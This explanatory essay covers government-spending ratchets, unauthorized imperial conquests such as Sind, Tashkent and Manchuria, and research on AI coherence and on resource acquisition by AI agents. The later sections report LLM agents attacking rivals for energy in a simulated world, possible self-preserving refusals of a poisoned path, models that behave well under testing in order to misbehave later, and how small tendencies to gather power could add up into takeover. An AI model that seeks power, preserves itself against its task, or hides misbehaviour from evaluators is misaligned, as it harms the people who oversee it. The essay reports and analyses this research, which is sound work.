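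The age of the population explains part of the later change. After accounting for the ratio of people under 20 or over 64 to those in between, Durevall and Henrekson found a stable link between income and spending for the whole period from 1920 to 2006. Age affects spending because many laws entitle everyone of a certain age to a payment or service. Suppose a state pays each pensioner 40% of average output per person. If pensioners increase from 15% to 20% of the population, pension spending rises from 6% to 8% of GDP without any new decision. This increase is as large as the whole ratchet Hercowitz and Strawczynski estimated, although they found no significant effect of ageing in their own data.

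Voters may also demand more spending. In a theory that Durevall and Henrekson attribute to Meltzer and Richard, government grows when poorer people gain the vote. For example, if five people earn 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130, a 10% tax raises 25, and sharing it equally gives each person 5. The three poorest gain because they pay only 1, 2 and 3. If all five can vote, the tax passes by three votes to two. If only the three richest can vote, it fails by two to one. Each voter can decide by comparing their tax with their payment, without any view on how large the government should be.

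Britain and Sweden both extended the vote in the decades when Wagner's law held, so it's hard to separate the effect of wider voting rights from that of rising incomes. The effect of taxation is hard to separate too, because both countries introduced an efficient system for collecting income tax around 1900, which made it easier to pay for whatever voters or politicians wanted.

### After the pandemic

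During the Covid-19 pandemic, US federal spending rose from about 21% of GDP in 2019 to about 31% in 2020, then fell to about 23% by 2024. British public spending rose from about 40% of GDP in the year before the pandemic to about 53% in its first year, and was still around 45% four years later. Sweden's share rose much less, from about 49% to 52%, and was back near its old level by 2022.

The American and British figures look like a ratchet, but other causes contributed. Higher interest payments account for more than half of the remaining American increase, partly because the government borrowed heavily during the pandemic and partly because interest rates rose. Ageing also raised spending in both countries. A few years of data cannot show whether the higher spending will last.

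Most of the formal emergency powers ended. The temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act had mostly expired by March 2022, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023 and its public health emergency a month later. Some measures outlasted them. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, began to cover many more video appointments under emergency rules in 2020, and Congress has repeatedly extended that coverage. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes research showing that the federal government also kept funding Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency.

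Data on regulation are less conclusive. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* reports that regulations in American states grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. These figures show that regulation grew faster during the crisis, but they don't show whether the new rules remained afterwards, because the pandemic was still going on in 2021.

### What national totals leave out

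Higgs warns in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that changes in a government's scope and power do not leave the kind of numerical record economists usually study. Higher spending doesn't always mean more power, since spending can rise just because more people reach pension age.

Researchers also cannot tell from spending totals who intended the growth. Peacock and Wiseman trace British support for more welfare spending back to at least 1906, so some politicians obtained in the 1940s what their parties had wanted for decades. But the totals include interest on war debt, which nobody had set out to increase. Ministers who planned a welfare state, voters who wanted pensions and officials who wanted larger budgets could each have produced the same rise in spending. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know who proposed each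 programme, what they expected it to become, and why their successors kept it.

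## Archives and coded histories: empires enlarged by local officials and soldiers

Letters survive from many imperial conquests, and they can show who wanted to expand, which is seldom clear from a government's spending totals. An officer who took a province without orders had to explain himself, and ministers then argued over whether to keep it. Historians have used this correspondence to study how far the European empires followed a plan made in the capital.

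### The historians' dispute

The historian John Robert Seeley made the best-known remark on the subject in 1883, when he wrote that the British seemed to have taken over half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". He was mainly complaining that the British took too little interest in their empire, but later historians treated the remark as a claim about why the empire grew.

In 1960, John Galbraith argued that unstable frontiers led the British Empire to expand even while ministers in London were trying to save money. A governor who faced raids from just beyond the border could act long before London replied, and often annexed the troubled district to restore order. The new border then ran beside another troubled district, so the next governor faced the same problem. Each governor was trying to pacify the neighbouring land, which required no view of how large the empire should be.

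Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher gave ministers a larger part. In their account, Victorian governments preferred to trade with and influence other countries without ruling them, and took formal control when a local crisis threatened that arrangement. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, for example, after a nationalist revolt that ministers thought endangered the Suez Canal. P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins placed the main cause in London. They argued that financiers, and the landed politicians who shared their schools and clubs, shaped imperial policy, and they explained the occupation of Egypt largely by British investors' loans there.

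People abroad could themselves help create interests in the capital. *Victorian origins* describes British "bridgeheads" overseas, whose growth depended on how well the people there exploited the surrounding trade, land, revenue and manpower. Success also made a bridgehead more attractive to influential people at home, whom its leaders courted through the press and friendly lobbies. Growth could therefore lead to more growth, by giving a bridgehead more resources for its next advance and more friends in London to defend it. The mining magnate Cecil Rhodes was especially good at winning such support. For his 1890 expedition into what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from prominent families so that the government would feel obliged to rescue them if they got into trouble.

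Histories that attribute an empire's growth to local officials and soldiers can leave these men's motives unexplained. Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, points out that historians have long credited the conquest of India to employees of the East India Company, the trading company that came to govern much of the country, but have seldom asked why those employees began to want an empire.

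### Why a capital keeps what it did not order

In *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, Anderson (2023) proposed a general explanation for conquests that nobody in the capital had ordered. In his account, people on the edge of a state or empire first take territory without authorization, and leaders in the capital then decide to keep it. He developed the explanation in a book, *Inadvertent Expansion*.

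The first step is likely when the capital has little control over its agents. In 1852, sending a message from London to Burma and getting a reply took about four months. The colonial secretary complained of one British official, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph," shortly before the official started a war against the Zulu kingdom in 1879. Officers on a frontier also saw its dangers and opportunities at close range, while ministers had to consider other frontiers, rival powers and the budget. Officers were more willing to take risks because they could expect the government to rescue them if they got into difficulty.

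At the second step, the seizure itself has changed the ministers' choice. Suppose that a territory is worth V to the capital, costs A to conquer and G to govern, and brings a probability p of a war that would cost L. Ministers who decide beforehand should approve the conquest only if

V > A + G + pL.

Once an officer has taken the territory, the cost of conquest is in the past. Withdrawal would also cost the ministers something in prestige and public support, which we can call D. They should now keep the territory if

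V + D > G + pL.

Suppose V is 100, A is 50, G is 80 and D is 20, with no danger of war. The ministers would refuse the conquest beforehand, because V is less than A + G, which is 130. They would keep it afterwards, because V + D is 120, which is more than G. A 10% chance of a war costing 1,000 would add 100 to the expected cost of keeping the territory, raising it to 180. That is more than 120, so they should give it back. Anderson likewise expects leaders to accept a seizure when it carries little risk of war, economic isolation or a crisis with another great power.

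A government can therefore end up with an empire even if it would have refused every expansion when asked in advance. This can happen even when its ministers are careful and consistent, because each officer acts before asking them and so changes the choice they face.

### Counting inadvertent gains

To find out how often this happened, Anderson compiled a list of 258 territorial gains by great powers between 1816 and 2014. The list, described in *Inadvertent Expansion*, includes only successful, coercive acquisitions of foreign territory that the state meant to keep, so it leaves out purchases and temporary occupations.

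Anderson then coded each gain as intentional if he found that the head of government or a senior minister had authorized it in advance. He coded it as inadvertent if one primary source, or at least two secondary sources, indicated that no such leader had. Of the 251 gains he could classify, 55 (22%) were inadvertent. The share would be 21% if none of the seven unclassified gains were inadvertent and 24% if all were.

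Britain made 20 of the inadvertent gains, France 19, Russia seven, Germany and Japan four each, and the United States one. The first was Florida in 1818 and the last was Manchuria in 1932. Each counts once whatever its size, so Tahiti has the same weight as Manchuria, which had 30 million people.

| Circumstances of the gain | Share that was inadvertent |
|---|---|
| No telegraph station in the territory | 38% |
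| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% |
| Low geopolitical risk | 32% |
| High geopolitical risk | 9% |

These differences fit the theory, though they shrink to 23 percentage points for the telegraph and 14 for risk when Anderson controls for the year, the distance from the capital, whether a wider war was under way, and several features of the conquering state. With these controls, neither distance nor democracy made a significant difference. The result for risk is weaker because it loses statistical significance when he controls for whether the territory was in sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 inadvertent gains took place.

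The list's most serious limitation is that it leaves out failed attempts. When an officer seized a village and the capital quietly told him to leave, historians may have no record of it. The 55 successes could have come from 60 unauthorized seizures or from 600, so the data cannot show how often capitals refused. They also cannot show why so few gains in risky places were inadvertent. Officers may have avoided those places, or ministers may have handed them back.

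Anderson suspects that he has undercounted, since leaders who had lost control of a subordinate had reason to hide it. But a minister who had privately wanted a conquest could also blame it on an ambitious general, which would inflate the count. Historians disagree about whether this happened in one of the cases below.

### Sind, 1843

Sir Charles Napier commanded the East India Company's forces in Sind, now a province of Pakistan. In 1842 he decided that its rulers were tyrannical and untrustworthy, and he wrote in his journal, "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so". In January 1843 he marched on the city of Hyderabad with about 3,000 men. The following month, at Miani, he defeated an army nearly four times as large, with 63 of his own men killed. He then deposed and exiled the rulers.

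The news appalled leaders in London, according to *Inadvertent Expansion*. The Company's directors passed a resolution condemning Napier and calling for the territory's return, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful. The cabinet kept Sind anyway. William Gladstone, then a cabinet member, later recalled that they had thought giving Sind up would do more harm than keeping it. No other powerful state had an important interest there, and the British had already lost lives in the conquest.

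The gain was inadvertent only from London's point of view. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, defended it in a letter to Queen Victoria, arguing that the British in India had overturned any balance of power and now had to remain supreme to survive. He feared that any sign of hesitation would unite the Indian states against them. By that logic, each conquest was a reason for the next, although Ellenborough's concern was the safety of British India and he proposed no final border.

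### Tashkent, 1865

By the 1850s, Russia had built two lines of forts southwards across the Central Asian steppe, with a gap of more than 1,000 kilometres between them. The government wanted to join the lines but had not agreed where. *Inadvertent Expansion* describes how Mikhail Cherniaev, an army officer, carried the frontier much further south than his superiors had approved:

1. In 1863, Cherniaev explored the gap under orders to use force only in extreme necessity. After defenders fired on him at the town of Suzaq, he bombarded it until it surrendered. The foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, praised the result, and the tsar ordered the army to join the lines.
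2. In June 1864, Cherniaev captured the town of Aulie-Ata, as instructed. In September he went on to take the city of Chimkent on his own responsibility. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, asked who could guarantee that he would not take Tashkent next.
3. In October, Cherniaev attacked Tashkent and failed, losing 16 men. Gorchakov told the other European powers in November that the Russian advance was over.
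4. In February 1865, Miliutin sent word that Cherniaev should do nothing without specific orders and reinforcements. He set out for Tashkent in April with 1,300 men, saying that the neighbouring state of Bukhara threatened the city.
5. In June he stormed Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia, with 1,950 men, of whom 28 died.

Tsar Alexander II called the conquest glorious. Gorchakov had opposed it, but he now wrote that retreat was unthinkable because Russia would seem to bow to Bukhara's ruler. Britain, the rival that worried him most, did almost nothing. Russia formally annexed the city in 1866.

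Morrison (2014), in *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?*, disputes this version using Russian archives. Officials on the frontier had proposed taking Tashkent since the late 1850s, and Miliutin had favoured a further advance. In February 1865, the governor of Orenburg told Cherniaev to help turn Tashkent into a state that was independent of its neighbours but a vassal of Russia. As Morrison notes, Cherniaev could hardly have done that without first expelling the garrison. Morrison concludes that the government had at least tacitly authorized the assault, and he warns that stories about uncontrollable officers let statesmen escape responsibility. In a later chapter, *The Search for a ‘Natural’ Frontier and the Fall of Tashkent, 1863–5*, Morrison (2020) attributes Cherniaev's apparent disobedience to ambiguity.

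Morrison's evidence makes Tashkent a doubtful example of inadvertent expansion, but it doesn't reveal a settled plan. The tsar's ministers had disagreed for years, and Cherniaev received some orders to wait and others to carry out a task that seemed to require an attack. Reclassifying Tashkent would lower Anderson's share of inadvertent cases only from 21.9% to 21.5%. It matters more how many of the other 54 cases would also look different after an equally thorough search of the archives.

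The same archives also contain a reason for the advance that resembles Galbraith's unstable frontier. The earlier line of forts ran through poor land, where the garrisons depended on supplies from far away. One governor calculated in 1861 that the steppe forts cost up to 700,000 silver roubles a year, while a levy on the nomads' dwellings brought in no more than 200,000. He proposed advancing to Tashkent, where farmers grew plenty of grain. The officials who ordered the first forts had thus created an unforeseen need for more territory. Some advisers recommended retreating to the old border, but the government rejected this for reasons of prestige.

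### Manchuria, 1931–32

Tokyo had a telegraph link to Manchuria, in north-eastern China, but could not control the Kwantung Army, the force of about 10,400 that guarded Japan's railway there. Under the Japanese constitution, the armed forces answered to the emperor, not the cabinet. Field officers also had wide freedom to plan operations, and the army was the main source of news from the region.

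Two Kwantung Army officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted Manchuria's resources for a future war with the West. They began planning an invasion in 1929, and Ishiwara wrote that the army could stage an incident and "force the nation to go along". According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, rumours of the plot reached Tokyo in the summer of 1931. The War Ministry sent a general to stop it, but an accomplice in Tokyo warned the plotters, who brought the invasion forward from 27 to 18 September. Itagaki took the general to a restaurant, where the general drank until he passed out.

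That night a Kwantung Army lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway, and the army blamed Chinese soldiers. It attacked a barracks housing as many as 10,000 Chinese troops, whose commander had ordered them not to resist. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and agreed to contain the fighting, but the army kept advancing, sometimes using unrest provoked by its own agents as an excuse.

Ministers feared Soviet intervention and economic sanctions, but the Soviet Union stayed out and other governments responded mildly. Newspapers and the public celebrated the victories, and officers in Japan plotted a coup in which they would kill the prime minister. His cabinet fell in December. The next cabinet was more willing to accept the conquest, and a Japanese puppet state was in place by March 1932.

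Ishiwara and Itagaki had a plan for the whole of Manchuria, so the case is a poor example of growth without a plan. It shows that a small part of a state can plan for the whole and impose that plan on the leaders it nominally obeys. An observer who knew only that Japan had taken Manchuria might assume that the government had intended the conquest, which its ministers had spent months resisting.

### A conquest that Russia gave back

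In 1871, six years after the fall of Tashkent, another Russian general seized land without permission. Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor-general of Russian Turkestan, knew that his government had forbidden him to conquer Chinese territory. But a rebellion was disrupting the border, and he sent 1,850 men into the Ili valley in western China. Their commander declared the valley part of Russia forever.

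The Russian government promised to return the valley once China had regained control of the surrounding region, which seemed unlikely to happen soon. When a Chinese army retook the region within seven years, the Russians demanded large concessions before they would return the valley. A Chinese envoy agreed to them in 1879, but his government rejected the treaty, sentenced him to death and prepared for war.

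Russian ministers had the usual reasons for keeping a conquest. They worried about prestige and public opinion, and Russian businesses had settled in the valley. But Russia had only about 5,000 soldiers in the area, while China was believed to have up to 180,000, and a recent war against the Ottoman Empire had drained the treasury. Russia signed a new treaty in 1881 and gave up most of the valley in 1882, in return for nine million roubles and a strip of land for refugees.

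Kaufman and Cherniaev served the same tsar in the same part of the world, so the comparison is unusually close. It supports Anderson's claim that ministers give way when the danger is great enough. But the check took more than a decade to work, and it depended on China's army as well as the Russian government's judgement.

Governments have also refused territorial gains for other reasons. Britain returned a region of southern Africa in 1835 partly because it seemed worthless and partly because the treatment of people there had caused outrage. A government may also later reverse its refusal. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, France gave back Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, after an officer seized it in 1873, but kept it after another officer seized it again ten years later. French ministers wrongly thought China would not fight over it the second time.

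### How much of the growth was unplanned

Leaders in the capital authorized 196 of the 251 territorial gains, or 78%. The other 55 also depended on earlier decisions, since an officer could exceed his orders on a distant frontier only after a government had put an army there. The great powers therefore did not acquire most of their territory by accident.

Anderson coded who ordered each acquisition, not whether it belonged to a larger design, so his data do not establish that anyone planned the empires as a whole. If ten cabinets each approved five conquests for their own reasons, all fifty would be intentional, even if nobody had imagined the resulting empire. Showing a unified plan would require other evidence, such as a document that set out the final borders and guided later decisions.

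Unlike ants or tumour cells, the officers had plans of their own. Napier wanted Sind and Cherniaev wanted Tashkent. But nobody, at least in Galbraith's account, had in mind the sum of many such local aims. Every gain also needed ministers' consent, at least afterwards, and they could refuse it. A government that repeatedly accepts such gains has in effect chosen a policy of accepting them.

Rewards may have helped the habit spread by giving other officers a reason to copy it. The tsar recalled Cherniaev for his constant disobedience but embraced him on his return, and in 1882 Cherniaev became governor-general of the whole region. Ishiwara received a medal and early promotion. In February 1932, Japan's new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, warned a senior officer that subordinates might make a habit of acting together and expecting approval afterwards. Naval and army officers killed Inukai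 three months later. These cases do not show how often officers copied such behaviour.

Better communications and firmer civilian control seem to have stopped the strongest states from expanding this way. Anderson found no inadvertent gain by a great power after Manchuria, though he found only four gains of any kind after 1945. Among all states, about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without orders from civilian leaders. In 1995, for example, Ecuadorian troops helped start a war with Peru by occupying a disputed valley, apparently without their president's permission.

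### Did war remove the less expansive states?

Selection among states could also favour expansion without any ruler seeking a large empire, if states that conquered their neighbours survived and the others disappeared. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of this idea, which he summed up as "war made the state, and the state made war". He estimated that Europe had about 200 independent political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

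Such a fall could greatly change the mix of states even if none were copied. Suppose 20 of the 200 were unusually expansive. If all 20 survived, they would make up 80% of the final 25. If survival had nothing to do with expansiveness, only two or three would be left. The fall in numbers fits both possibilities.

In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) combined records of European conflicts with maps of changing borders from 1490 to 1790. They found strong evidence that war had contributed to territorial expansion, especially that of the great powers, whether they analyzed the whole system of states, individual states, or pairs of states. But they found little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest and absorption.

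In one model of territorial expansion, a large state has more people to tax and recruit, so it is more likely to win a war and grow larger still, while a state that loses land becomes an easier target. Alliances, rearmament and difficult terrain slow this feedback, which helps explain why no single state took over Europe. The feedback can enlarge a state even if its rulers are no more aggressive than their neighbours.

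Other scholars doubt that conquest explains even which states survived. Scott Abramson, whose maps Cederman and colleagues used, found that larger states were more likely to disappear and that the average size of European states fell between 1100 and 1790, measured on a scale that gives the very largest less influence. Cederman and colleagues reply that he did not link his maps to data on wars and that his analysis starts too early for Tilly's theory. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma accept that the number of states fell but attribute this to royal marriages and inheritance rules, which could unite two kingdoms without a battle. Hendrik Spruyt points out that weak states often survived by bargaining and making alliances.

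None of these findings directly shows whether less expansive states disappeared faster. Size is a poor measure of expansiveness, because a small state may start a war and lose everything, and a large one may have inherited most of its land. The evidence that war enlarged some states is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it eliminated peaceful ones.

States could also copy methods of expansion from one another, without any state being eliminated. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much money and food from conquered parts of Germany that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home, and Prussia later copied the practice. Peter the Great rebuilt Russia's army on Western lines after fighting the Swedes, then used it to take land around the Baltic.

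## Rankings and measurements of coherence in organisms, organizations and AI models

Japan gained Manchuria in 1931 even though its ministers were trying to stop the army from taking it. The Japanese state was not very coherent at the time, because no single consistent set of goals explains what it did. Many fears about AI instead assume a highly intelligent, coherent system that takes over the world in single-minded pursuit of one slightly wrong goal. Researchers have therefore tried to find out whether greater intelligence brings greater coherence, using a survey and tests of AI models.

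### The 2023 survey

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that intelligence and coherence go together. He argued that humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning.

1. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organizations, 60 entities in all.
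2. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence. The instructions told them to judge capability and to ignore how well an entity used it.
3. Six ranked all 60 by coherence. They had to consider how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself.

One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence, but nobody ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

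Among living creatures, organizations and AI models, the entities that one group of raters ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent. Jakub Kraus, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, describes this relationship as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations. Raters also considered AI models much less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since greater intelligence persists in a species only if animals use it in ways that raise their fitness.

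The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests they understood the question differently. Some of the intelligence rankings are also odd. Only two of the five raters placed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree, according to a commenter in an online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The commenter also thought the people on the list, taken alone, gave the hypothesis little support. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

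### What the raters may have measured

A simple entity can look coherent because it does very little. In another copy of the same discussion, a commenter called Unnamed objected that the survey's idea of coherence favours simple responses to a stimulus, which resemble the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of settings. A second commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The oak would not pull the lever even when thirsty, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour can be described more simply. Army ants also stop looking purposeful when their trail forms a circle.

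The coherence question also combined having few, simple goals with having parts that don't work against each other. A commenter on a later critique, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that an agent could have complicated goals and pursue them without undermining itself. A large hospital, for example, treats patients, trains doctors and runs laboratories, so raters who looked for a single goal would rank its coherence low, but those who checked whether its parts work against each other might rank it high.

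The organizations raise a separate problem. The person who listed them probably thought of well-known ones, and an organization can become well known by being intelligent or by being coherent. This selection can make intelligence seem to reduce coherence even if the two are unrelated. Suppose that, of 400 organizations, 100 are both intelligent and coherent, 100 are only intelligent, 100 are only coherent, and 100 are neither. If the last 100 stay obscure, the list contains the other 300. Half of the intelligent organizations on it are coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones.

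Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing opinions with a measurement. A researcher would identify the resource that limits an entity, such as food for an animal or staff time for an organization, and estimate how much of it goes to activities that don't serve survival, reproduction or the organization's mission. The researcher would still have to judge, for instance, whether a charity's fundraising serves its mission, and the answer would greatly change the score of an organization like the March of Dimes.

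### Coherence and effectiveness

Even if the survey is right that more intelligent entities are less coherent, they are not necessarily less powerful. In the discussion of the survey, the AI researcher Lauro Langosco argued that humans may be a hot mess but influence their environment far more than any other animal. Another commenter argued that a person may be much less coherent than an amoeba but still kills large numbers of amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain, often without knowing they are there. Raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it makes laws that bind more than 300 million people.

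Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated this objection. He suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly

effectiveness = capability × share of capability used coherently.

Suppose one entity has 10 units of capability and uses 80% of them coherently, while another has 100 units and uses 30% coherently. Their effectiveness is 8 and 30, so the second entity is much less coherent but almost four times as effective. In general, if capability doubles, effectiveness falls only if the coherent share drops by more than half. The survey does not show whether capability or the coherent share changes faster, because it produced rankings, which do not measure the size of differences.

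AI developers also have reasons to care about the product of intelligence and coherence. One commenter argued that companies train AI systems to be useful, and that an intelligent system that is too incoherent to finish its work will lose customers to one that can finish it.

### Bias and variance in the errors of AI models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about AI models with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

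error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of its results around their average. Suppose the right result is 10. A model that produces 13 every time has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that produces 7, 10 and 13 equally often has no bias and a variance of 6. One that alternates between 11 and 15 has an average of 13, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, which add up to a total error of 13.

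The researchers defined a model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0% for the first model, 100% for the second and 31% for the third. Errors would be mostly bias in a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal and mostly variance in a hot mess.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each task at least 30 times.

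The clearest result is that, on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could have produced this pattern. The researchers therefore split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but variance made up substantially more of its error. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the variance share for most models.

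Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

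Other measures suggest that more capable models are more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models' choices between outcomes form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared 8,000 runs by AI agents and found that the most accurate model also varied its actions least. However, consistency was a poor sign of success on hard tasks. Automatic scoring marked the answer wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently, though about 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently.

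These findings are compatible because they concern different things. A model can have consistent preferences and make few mistakes, even if those mistakes vary from run to run. In the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of Hägele's co-authors accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured, which was closer to the consistency of errors across runs.

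### What the share of variance leaves out

A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even when its bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 10 to 4 and variance from 10 to 6, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 60%.

The way the researchers scored multiple-choice questions makes this worse. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that when each run gives a single answer and the right answer is the most common one, nearly all of the error on that question counts as variance. The share is close to 100% whether a model is right 29 times out of 30 or 16 times out of 30. The measure therefore tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model changes its answer less often.

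This flaw might explain some of the rise with model size on hard questions. It can't explain the drop on easy questions, where larger models were also more accurate. It also doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning, which the criticism weakens least because the two halves of the answers were about equally accurate.

The share also does not measure harm. In the critique's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is highly incoherent, but whether that is reassuring depends on what the small bias does. A wrong answer to a chemistry question and an unauthorized bank transfer could contribute equally to the error, and a broken model that gives the same useless answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Some variation is also deliberate and serves a single goal, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably.

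Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would much prefer the model in the critique's example to one whose errors were mostly bias, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to add up to consistent pursuit of any goal across copies or over time. He also argued that companies work hard to reduce errors but put no real pressure on how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. A commenter on the critique defended the study, arguing that a highly competent model with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, so a high share of variance is some evidence against that combination.

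This defence is reasonable for the tasks in the study, but the study may have left out the most important errors. A model that behaved well during tests in order to misbehave later would show no errors in them. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they believed training had rewarded the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Making a model more consistent would not necessarily help, since *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) argues that consistency training can strengthen bad behaviour as well as good.

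### Whether incoherence limits the accumulation of power

A small bias can matter more than a large variance when gains add up. Suppose an AI agent should acquire nothing beyond what its task requires, but each of its actions gains an extra 0.1 units of some resource on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For a single action, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1, so variance makes up 99% of the error. The gains and losses would look random to an observer. After 10,000 independent actions, the expected total is 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 100. The squared bias of the total is 1,000,000 and its variance is 10,000, so variance makes up 1% of the error.

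When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If many copies of a model act separately, their random errors could similarly cancel out, leaving the tendency they share.

The calculation assumes that the actions are independent, that the gains last and nobody takes them back, and that the average gain is above zero. Independence is more plausible for separate copies than for successive steps of one task, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. Neither the survey nor the 2026 study measured the average gain. Researchers have to test whether it is above zero by observing whether AI agents acquire resources without being told to.

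Incoherence limits a plan much more when its steps depend on each other. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the plan, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A system that tried to seize power in one long, secret operation would face this problem unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. An empire that expands one district at a time avoids it, because when an attack on one town fails, the empire keeps the towns it already holds.

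Incoherence can also help people keep a system in check. Sohl-Dickstein argued that erratic behaviour would be obvious throughout a system's development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it was too late. Dramatic failures are more likely to be obvious than a gain of a tenth of a unit per action, which an observer would have trouble distinguishing from chance. According to Kraus, Sohl-Dickstein later said that people losing control to a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible risk.

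## Experiments on AI agents: whether they acquire resources without being told to

If AI agents have even a small tendency to acquire resources, it could add up over thousands of actions. An AI agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly so that the model can act and see the results. Researchers have put such agents in simulated worlds with scarce resources and given them ordinary computer work, and recorded what the agents took when nobody had told them to accumulate anything.

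### A simulated world with food and rivals

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of agents that compete for food. An agent used one unit of energy per step when it stayed still and two when it moved, and it gained 50 from each food source. Agents could also share energy, attack neighbours, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The researchers set no goal in the prompt, but they did tell each agent that it would die without energy and that it could "attack and kill other agents" to take theirs.

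In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably about six trials per model.

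The researchers think that models absorb survival habits from human writing. This could happen in two ways. A model may have learned a general habit, such as taking energy when its own runs low, and the scene sets it off. Or it may imitate stories in which starving people turn on each other. A third possibility is that the model pursues survival as a goal and works out that attacking would help. The explanations make roughly these predictions:

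| Change to the experiment | Learned habit | Imitation of stories | Pursuit of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene differently, with the same payoffs | Little change if the cue remains | Large change | Little change |
| Make the resource useless, with the same description | Little change | Little change | Large drop |
| Make the resource useful in an unfamiliar setting | Drop | Depends on the stories it resembles | Little change |

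Masumori and Ikegami tried the first kind of change by adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a real survival instinct, because they became rarer when the model was told it was in a game. But a model imitating a story would also act differently if told it was in a game. With six trials per condition, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

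In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. Three models that always complied when the path was safe complied only 33% of the time when it was poisoned. The drop could reflect self-preservation, or the agents may have seen no reason to set out because they expected to die before reaching the treasure.

### Taking more than survival requires

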